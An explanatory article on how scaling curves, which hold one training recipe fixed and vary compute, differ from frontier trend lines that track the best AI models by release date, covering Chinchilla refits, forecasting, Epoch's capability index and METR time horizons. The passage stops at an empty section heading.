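# Fixed-recipe scaling curves and frontier trends over time

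## Two charts of AI progress that look alike

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. Researchers usually chart their improvement against either the amount of computation used to train a model or its release date. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a chart of each kind for nearly the same quantity, the error its models make in predicting the company's own computer code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots error against training compute, with a curve fitted to much smaller models that extends down to GPT-4. The chart that OpenAI released in November 2026, with a post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, plots error against date for the company's successive models from GPT-3.5 onward.

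The 2023 chart shows a scaling curve, the fitted relation between performance and scale when a developer keeps the training method fixed. The 2026 chart resembles a frontier trend line, which a researcher fits to the best results by any model, plotted against release date, but it covers only OpenAI's models. People often mistake one kind of line for the other. Forecasts of AI and many arguments about whether progress has stalled rely on extending such lines, so confusing the two can lead to serious errors.

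### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model handles text as *tokens*, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives a model the words "I really like" and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing the same for every token in a test text and averaging the results gives the *loss*, which the 2026 chart labels log-perplexity.

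A probability of 1 for the right token adds nothing to the loss, a probability of one half adds 0.69, and a probability of one in ten adds 2.3, so lower is better. GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 on the 2026 chart, which means it gave the right token a probability of about 40% on average (using the geometric mean). A loss of 0.8 would correspond to 45%.

Both charts use code that OpenAI kept out of training, so a model cannot score well by memorising it. The charts are closely but not exactly comparable. The 2023 chart gives loss in bits per word and the 2026 chart in natural-log units per token, and one bit equals 0.69 of those units. The samples of code may also differ. The GPT-4 report describes a dataset derived from the internal codebase, while the 2026 series uses a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI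 speed limit*. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), passes on a worry that the 2026 chart may not correct for the change. Longer tokens each contain more text to predict, so loss per token can rise without the model getting worse.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will type next. The loss therefore has a floor, and better training can remove only the part above it, called the *reducible loss*. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not know what the floor is for its own code.

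*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) puts the training of the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at about 30.8 million chip-hours on 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors, or eighty days of continuous work. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) If each processor managed 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate, the total comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not given such a count for GPT-4. Its 2023 chart sets GPT-4's compute at 1 and shows the compute of smaller models as fractions of that.

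*Pretraining* is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict tokens in a large corpus. The resulting model is called a *base model*. Developers then train it further to follow instructions or to work through long chains of reasoning. Both OpenAI charts measure the result of pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity, so charts like these do not show improvements of this kind.

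Last, the *training recipe* is everything about a training run except its size: the architecture of the model, the mixture of data, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule, and the rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more data. OpenAI states that it used the same methodology to train GPT-4 and the smaller models in its 2023 chart. Outsiders cannot check this, because the GPT-4 report withholds the architecture, the dataset and the training method.

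### Why the lines come out straight

Loss tends to fall with compute as a *power law*. Multiply the compute by ten and the loss shrinks by some fixed proportion; multiply by ten again and it shrinks by the same proportion again. With $C$ for compute, $L$ for loss, and $a$ and $b$ for positive constants:

$$L = a\,C^{-b} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \log L = \log a - b \log C$$

The version on the right describes a straight line with slope $-b$. So a power law is straight on a chart with both axes logarithmic, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

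A straight line on these charts can still represent slow progress. Lu takes 0.048 as a typical value of $b$ for language models. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord complains that the famous scaling plots of 2020 make this hard for a casual reader to see. The logarithmic axes make diminishing returns look like steady progress. The plotting software had also cropped and stretched the axes to make each line run from corner to corner, so the apparent steepness carries no information.

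OpenAI fitted its 2023 curve with an added constant for the irreducible loss, so the fitted total loss levels off towards that constant as compute grows. On log-log axes, the total loss therefore bends even when the power law holds exactly. Only the reducible loss, which is the total minus the constant, gives a straight line.

*Exponential growth* has a different formula. A quantity $H$ that starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months reaches, after $t$ months:

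$$H = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \log H = \log H_0 + \frac{\log 2}{d}\,t$$

Time enters here as plain $t$, with no logarithm, so the line is straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is an ordinary calendar. The best-known chart of this type in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, a one-hour horizon grows to two hours after seven months and to about eleven hours after two years.

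A step to the right on a log-log scaling curve can mean ten times the compute, which someone has to pay for, while on a chart of frontier progress over time it means only that another year has passed, whether or not anyone trained a model.

### A fixed recipe against a moving one

A scaling curve shows how much a given recipe improves with more compute. A frontier trend line shows how good the field's best models were at each date. The trend line can rise because developers spent more, found a better architecture, cleaned up their data, added a new kind of training, or did several of these at once.

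Changing the axis labels does not turn one kind of chart into the other. Raschka remarked that he would love to see OpenAI's 2026 chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would be useful, but it would not show a scaling curve, because the recipe changed from point to point. OpenAI credits the chart's steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and readers cannot tell from the chart alone how much each contributed.

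Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the first people to document scaling laws, made much the same distinction in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He says scaling laws hold "all else equal". In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Separately, he says, new ideas shift the whole curve. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog, Amodei counts among these ideas changes to the model's architecture and ways of running it more efficiently on the hardware, and he also mentions new generations of hardware.

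Amodei's horizontal axis is money. A cheaper chip shifts a curve drawn against dollars, because the same budget covers more operations. It doesn't shift a curve drawn against FLOP, because the model still needs as many operations as before, though the developer can afford to go further along the curve. A better architecture can shift the curve on either axis. Anyone comparing two scaling curves needs to check which horizontal axis each one uses.

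A scaling curve also has no dates in it. Lu calls the classical scaling laws "inherently static" and derives dates from them only by assuming a rate of efficiency growth that combines hardware and methods. With the same exponent of 0.048, reducing the loss to 68% of its present value requires about 3,000 times the compute. If the power supply stays constant, Lu's formula gives about 20 years when efficiency doubles every two years, and about six when it doubles every six months. The scaling curve is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed rate of efficiency growth. Because the paper assumes these rates rather than measuring them, Lu's figures are best read as an illustration of how much the timeline depends on them.

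### Why people merge the two lines

Both charts often show progress as a straight line, so a reader may not check whether the horizontal axis is compute or time. Compute has also grown over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold about every eighteen months, so in recent years the models trained with more compute have mostly been the later ones.

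*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score per model. The score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the paper also extends the frontier of that score in a straight line over time. Both analyses are reasonable, but someone who saw only the two slopes could mistake them for one finding.

The link between compute and dates is looser than the average growth rates suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats the estimate that compute has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, but notes that Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. A tenfold increase would take nearly six years at the low end and about eleven months at the high end. The trend in OpenAI's 2026 chart is also irregular. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly differs between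 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and then drops a long way.

This confusion can affect careful measurements too. Researchers have usually measured algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that give the same performance for less compute, as a rate per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of this gain may depend on growth in compute, because some methods save more at larger scales. If so, some of the progress attributed to time came from scale, and slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

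METR's chart of time horizons, which spread widely in the spring of 2025, plots time horizon against release date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it "The latest AI scaling graph" in the title of their critique. But the chart has no compute axis, and its points come from many recipes, so it cannot show what more compute would do for any one of them.

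In fairness to Marcus and Davis, their argument doesn't depend on the label. They object mainly to the vertical axis, which they think is arbitrary because the time a task takes people depends on many things besides its difficulty for a machine. They also object to readers who stretched a result about software tasks to cover all of cognition. A more accurate title wouldn't affect either objection, and plenty of people in AI use "scaling" loosely for anything that goes up.

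Still, Marcus had used the word more strictly a few months before, in *A new AI scaling law shell game* (November 2024). There he described scaling laws as a claim that one could predict a model's performance from its data, parameters and compute, and complained that people had since stretched the term to cover much vaguer hopes. METR's chart is not a scaling graph by that definition. He also claimed that longer pretraining was no longer delivering the gains the laws had predicted. METR's rising line is consistent with that claim, because models can improve from one release to the next through changes of recipe while each recipe's own curve flattens. Even if he was right, a flattening curve would not be enough to show that METR's line was about to bend.

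## The scaling curve: one recipe, more compute

A scaling curve comes from a controlled experiment. Researchers use one training recipe to train models at different scales, measure each model's loss on the same held-out text, and fit a formula to the results. Because only the scale changes, they can attribute differences in loss to scale. Developers find these curves useful because they can extend the formula to estimate the loss of a training run before doing it.

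Scale here means the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$, which together determine the training compute $C$. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, so $C \approx 6ND$.

### Where the curves came from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted curves to models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their main models were all Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, and were all trained on the same collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs also used the same optimiser, number of steps and schedule for the *learning rate*, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

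Loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.050. The team saw no flattening at the largest amounts of compute it tested, though it noted that the trend must eventually flatten. It also checked that a single number, $N$, can represent a model's size. With $N$ fixed, the ratio of width to depth could vary by up to a factor of 40 with little effect on loss.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then examined how to divide a given compute budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into parameters, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, or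 roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

The team tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about four times its data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. So Kaplan's curve could be straight and still describe a recipe that wasted compute, because a straight line is evidence only that a recipe scales predictably.

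### The formula and its exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the final losses of their runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss and $E$ is its floor. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. $A$ and $B$ set how large these penalties are, while the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. The researchers estimate all five constants by fitting the formula to the measured losses, using a measure of misfit that limits the weight of outlying runs.

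To get a curve against compute alone, we need the best split of each budget. Substitute $D = C/(6N)$ into the formula and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. The result is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, moving a little compute from data to parameters gains exactly as much as it loses. Combining the condition with $C = 6ND$ gives the best model size and the best amount of data:

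$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Putting these back into the two penalties makes both shrink at the same rate, so they merge into a single power law with some constant $K$:

$$L - E = K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the reducible loss. With the values of Hoffmann and colleagues, $\gamma$ is about 0.15.

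Those values were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data for 245 of the runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original team's search for the best fit had stopped too early because they averaged the misfit over runs instead of summing it. Their published constants also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and their other two methods supported roughly that ratio. The refit agrees with 20 and raises $\gamma$ to about 0.18.

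| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $\beta$ (tokens) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| $E$ (floor) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $\gamma$ (compute) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | 70% | 66% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

The last two rows follow from $\gamma$. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-\gamma}$, and halving that loss takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times the compute. The compute needed to halve the loss is sensitive to small errors in $\gamma$. The refit has a standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent, and moving both by that amount in the same direction changes the factor of 50 to about 40 or 60.

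The refitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss to about 0.10, lowering the total by less than 3%, to 1.92. The original constants give a lower floor and a reducible loss of about 0.23 for the same model. Nobody observes the floor directly, so any estimate of the reducible loss depends on the fit.

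In the Forethought essay, Ord calculated that halving the loss takes a million times the compute. This doesn't contradict the factor of 50, because he used Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, which comes from a formula with no floor, and applied it to the total loss. Under the refitted formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of 1.97 is well below the floor.

### Predicting a large run in advance

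Researchers can best test a curve on a run they left out of the fit, preferably one much larger than the others. The GPT-4 report describes such a test. OpenAI fitted $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $b$ is negative and $c$ is the floor, to runs of the same methodology with, in its words, "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4". It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's partial results, and reports that the final loss matched the prediction with high accuracy.

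OpenAI announced this forecast only after it had succeeded, and kept the recipe secret. In 2026, Marin, a project that publishes its models, code and data, ran a more open test. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the Marin Community's public page for one model in its Delphi series, gives the full recipe. The team registered a forecast for its largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens using 10²³ FLOP. The forecast relied on runs with at least 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

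A scaling curve is so flat that small errors in loss correspond to large errors in compute. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, near Chinchilla's own scale, a 1% error in total loss is equivalent to about a factor of two in compute, and a 0.2% error to about 15%. If Delphi's curve has a similar shape, the team's forecast, which was off by 0.2%, was very good.

The accuracy of a forecast depends on the forecasting method as well as the recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting seven large Delphi runs from the 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 on average, in natural-log units. The plain Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149, about eight times as much, although every run followed the same recipe. Other researchers have had less success than Marin. A survey cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and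 unreliable when they were based on small models. OpenAI and Marin have shown that forecasts over a factor of hundreds or thousands in compute are possible, but not that a typical scaling curve supports them.

### What counts as one recipe

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* gives the usual requirement that the models share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in parameter count and training size. In practice, other settings have to change with size too. It is therefore more useful to treat runs as one recipe if the developer could write down, before seeing the results, a rule that turns any compute budget into complete instructions for a run. The rule can give different settings at different sizes.

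A learning-rate schedule that changes with size can pass this test. Delphi's rule multiplies the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. At 600 billion tokens, that factor alone cuts the rate to about a fifth. Keeping the schedule identical at every size can distort the curve. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, and Hoffmann's team argued that this made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. The error contributed to Kaplan's advice to put so much compute into adding parameters.

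Tuning by hand at each size is harder to classify. The curve then also reflects how thoroughly the engineers searched for good settings, and they can search far more thoroughly at small sizes. OpenAI notes that extensive tuning isn't feasible for a run as large as GPT-4. If a team tunes its small models thoroughly and its large ones hardly at all, the curve will look flatter than it would if every size were tuned equally well.

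Changing the data mixture changes the recipe, because the floor $E$ depends on the kind of text and better data can also change how much each extra token helps. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that changes in optimisation or data distribution "can change the curve itself". If a developer trains the small models on raw web text and the large one on carefully filtered text, the results mix the effects of scale and data. Testing the same models on other text does not change the recipe. When Kaplan's team tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss kept improving almost in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, at a slightly different level.

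Some researchers include the mixture in the formula as a variable. *InfoLaw* (2026) uses such a formula to predict the loss for unseen mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15%. The formula covers many recipes, and choosing one mixture and varying only the scale gives a scaling curve.

Changing the optimiser also changes the recipe. Kaplan's team did this for models above a billion parameters because they ran short of memory. Such a switch can put a step in the line without changing its slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares two common optimisers, and also compares a modern Transformer with one lacking several improvements made since 2017. In both comparisons the advantage was about the same at every scale, so the curve shifted but kept its slope. The Transformers in these tests had at most 29 million parameters, so the result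 may not hold for much larger models. A few changes do alter the slope, such as the move from an older architecture to Transformers, and these matter a great deal as compute grows.

Now take a family of models in several sizes, all trained on the same corpus for the same number of tokens. This is one recipe, but its rule is to spend all extra compute on parameters. In the formula, $D$ no longer changes and the data penalty becomes part of the floor:

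$$L = \left(E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and the refitted constants, the new floor is 1.89 instead of 1.82. The loss above this floor shrinks with compute at an exponent of about 0.35, roughly twice the compute-optimal value, but the total loss approaches a higher limit. Estimating a compute-optimal exponent from such a family would therefore give the wrong number.

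Developers often have good reasons to depart from the compute-optimal split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company may train it on far more data than the ratio suggests. If the company uses different ratios for its small and large models, without a rule connecting them, the models don't lie on a single scaling curve.

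Runs that repeat data can still follow one recipe if they all repeat it the same number of times. Hoffmann's runs used less text than the corpus held, so every token was new. A developer could instead train every model on its data four times, enlarging the corpus along with the model, and that would also be one recipe, with its own constants. But if the small models see only new text and the largest has to repeat text because the corpus ran out, the largest run follows a different recipe. Training on a page a second time usually improves a model less than training on a new page, but the formula counts both as equal additions to $D$.

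### What the curve leaves out

The formula contains no dates or prices. A company deciding whether to go ahead with a run also needs to know what chips and electricity cost and what customers would pay for the model, and it has to get that information elsewhere.

The curves here also describe only pretraining. Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, with different inputs and different measures of success.

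A forecast of loss is not enough to predict abilities, because loss averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. The Marin team found that scores on standard tests stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, while the model's underlying probabilities improved smoothly.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong answers as the main reason that such scores are hard to predict from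 scale.

Marin forecasts test scores in two steps. It first uses compute to predict a smooth measure, such as the probability of the right answer, and then converts that measure into a score using an S-shaped curve. The team fits this curve to outside models, which follow other recipes, so the forecast is no longer based on a single-recipe experiment. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries the same procedure on Delphi and finds that the predicted accuracy is very sensitive to small errors in the first step. Where the curve is steep, a slight error in predicted loss can change the forecast from failure to success.

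### How a curve can fail

A scaling curve can mispredict a larger run even when the developer follows the recipe exactly, because the power law is fitted to existing runs and the line may bend beyond them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a formula for such bends, made of nearly straight segments with smooth joins. But the formula is of little help if the bend comes after the largest existing run and leaves no trace in the runs before it.

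Hoffmann's data showed hints of curvature. The floor, $E$, causes some of the bend in a plot of total loss, but the team also found a slight bend in the relation between compute and the best model size. The floor cannot explain that second bend, because $E$ drops out when we solve for $N$. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests for curvature using the 245 recovered runs. It fits a power law and a curved surface to models of up to 4 billion parameters and uses both to predict the larger ones. The power law was off by 1.34% on average and the curved surface by 0.79%.

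That is decent evidence for a mild bend, though the data are rough. Besiroglu's team could read the losses only to within about 0.01, or around 0.4% for a loss of 2.5. A curved surface that predicts well just outside the fitted range may also predict badly further out. The quadratic used here eventually turns upwards or falls below any floor.

An apparent bend can come from using the wrong formula. Hoffmann's formula adds separate penalties for parameters and data, whereas Kaplan's lets the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines these ideas in a new formula. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting bigger models was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula. For runs far outside the fitted range, the two formulas had almost the same error. If a different formula fits the same runs without a bend, the recipe may be scaling just as before.

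Even with the right formula, a forecast may be very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that difference arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

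A single miss is weak evidence that a curve has broken. The miss has to exceed both the range of forecasts from all the fits that suit the data and the variation between repeated runs, which Kaplan's team put at about 0.02. Several runs of increasing size that all miss in the same direction, by growing amounts, would be much stronger evidence. The developer should also retune the largest run and try again. If its loss returns to the line, the rule for setting the learning rate was at fault, and the power law may still hold.

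Running out of data would affect the curve differently. Under the refitted formula, the best amount of data grows with roughly the square root of compute, so a hundred times Chinchilla's compute calls for about ten times its data, or 14 trillion tokens. If the developer runs out of new text, the data penalty stops shrinking as before, and the loss approaches a higher floor as models grow. Kaplan's team saw this on deliberately small datasets, where adding parameters eventually stopped helping and the models began to overfit, meaning they learned details of the training text that did not carry over to new text. To tell a shortage of data from a bend in the power law, a developer can train two models of the same size for the same number of tokens, one on fresh text and one on repeated text. If only the model trained on repeated text misses the curve, the shortage of data is the cause.

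## The frontier trend line: the best model at each date

Analysts draw a frontier trend line from the scores of models that companies have already released, rather than by running an experiment. The slope depends on choices that readers can't always see on the chart.

### Drawing the line

The analyst needs a measure that covers both old and new models. She then goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one that beat everything before it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) this rule has the name "SOTA on release", short for state of the art. Applied to some leading models from late 2025, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it works like this:

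| Model | Release date | ECI | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | yes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | no |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | yes |

The last step is to fit a straight line $y = a + bt$, where $y$ is the score and $t$ the release date. The usual method picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible in total, which gives the slope

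$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

with bars for averages. Because each score counts in proportion to its distance from the average date, the oldest and newest models have the most influence on the slope.

Epoch AI fitted such a line, using data from 1 September 2026, to thirteen record-setters among models trained to reason at length, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, and Claude Fable 5 held the record with 162.5. An earlier analysis, using data to December 2025, found a faster trend starting in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. Dividing the total gain since GPT-4 in March 2023 by the time elapsed gives about 11 points a year.

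### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark can't support a line over several years, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones score near 100% on easy tests. The ECI gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them by the count of the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Epoch AI gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

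$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. With $a_j = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and two units above, 88%. The researchers choose all the abilities and difficulties together so that the formula matches the observed results as closely as possible.

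This allows a comparison between two models that have no benchmarks in common. If a 2023 model has scores only on easy benchmarks and a 2026 model only on hard ones, models from the intervening years with scores on both can link them. The comparison depends on these overlaps, and Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span many generations of models.

The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A rise of fourteen points a year is therefore 70% of the gap between those two models each year. A model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5, because Epoch could equally have set the two reference scores at 30 and 50.

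Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In an earlier table, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. Neither model has changed, but in the September 2026 table Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 and GPT-5.2 has 153.3, which puts GPT-5.2 ahead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that people already understand. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, and find or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures, which in the method of Kwa and colleagues has the form

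$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $p$ is the model's chance of completing it, and $\beta$ sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon is not a cutoff, since a model can complete some tasks above it and fail some below it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first gave that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives $\beta \approx 0.58$, which means success declines very gradually as tasks get longer. On that curve, the model would still complete about 28% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, and it would fail 20% of tasks that take 27 minutes.

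METR (2026) revised the measure in January, expanding its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimating 14 models. The new estimates were about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

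The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual values. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing what the number measures. That seems right, but part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

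### The best of many laboratories

Each point on a frontier trend line can come from a different company. Of the thirteen models on Epoch's current line, ten are OpenAI's, two are Google's, and one, Claude Fable 5, is Anthropic's. A reader can't infer Anthropic's rate of improvement from that line, because a company could double its rate while in second place without adding a model to the line.

Taking a maximum also favours lucky measurements. Suppose five companies release equally good models, and the measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. The best of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of ten would be 3.1 points too high. More competitors would therefore raise the record even if no model improved. The effect is probably smaller than this because the models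 take many of the same tests, so they share some of the measurement error. It hardly changes the long-run slope of 14 points a year, but it matters more for which model holds the record. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and the interval for its score extends about 3 points either way.

Failed training runs don't appear on the frontier line. If a company spends ten times as much on a new model and gets nothing better, it may never release the model, and the old record stands. The same run would fall far short of a scaling curve's prediction, so anyone checking the curve would want to see it. Because the frontier line tracks the best score so far, it can flatten but can't fall unless the analyst recalculates the scores.

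Even flattening is hard to see in a fit to only the record-setting models. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose at a rate of 18 points a year. No later model in Epoch's September data beat Claude Fable 5. Including the months after June lowers the rate since October to 13.5 points a year, though a single strong release could raise it again. In its April report, Epoch tried several remedies, including carrying the record forward day by day, and found that its main conclusions still held.

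### Release dates and training dates

Each point's horizontal position depends on when a company chose to release the model. That choice can reflect safety tests, a competitor's launch or a shortage of chips for serving customers, none of which changes what the model can do.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress, as Epoch AI warns. If a laboratory's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year and the laboratory releases once a year, its newest public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. Its public models gain an extra 5.5 points during the switch, although its internal pace never changed. To avoid this, Epoch also fitted curves to values it interpolated between successive records.

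Dating is sometimes unclear even for public models. Epoch AI's earlier table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 table separates a May version at 127.2 from a September version at 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, set a record according to the later table but not the earlier one.

### When the tasks run out

METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the suite contains enough long tasks that the model fails. Otherwise, many values of $h$ fit the results almost equally well. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its horizon. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

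METR now calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that solves nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so the chart may not show an acceleration or a slowdown beyond that point. The ECI has a similar weakness, but Epoch can add harder benchmarks more cheaply than METR can build and time tasks that take people a week.

### The choice of window

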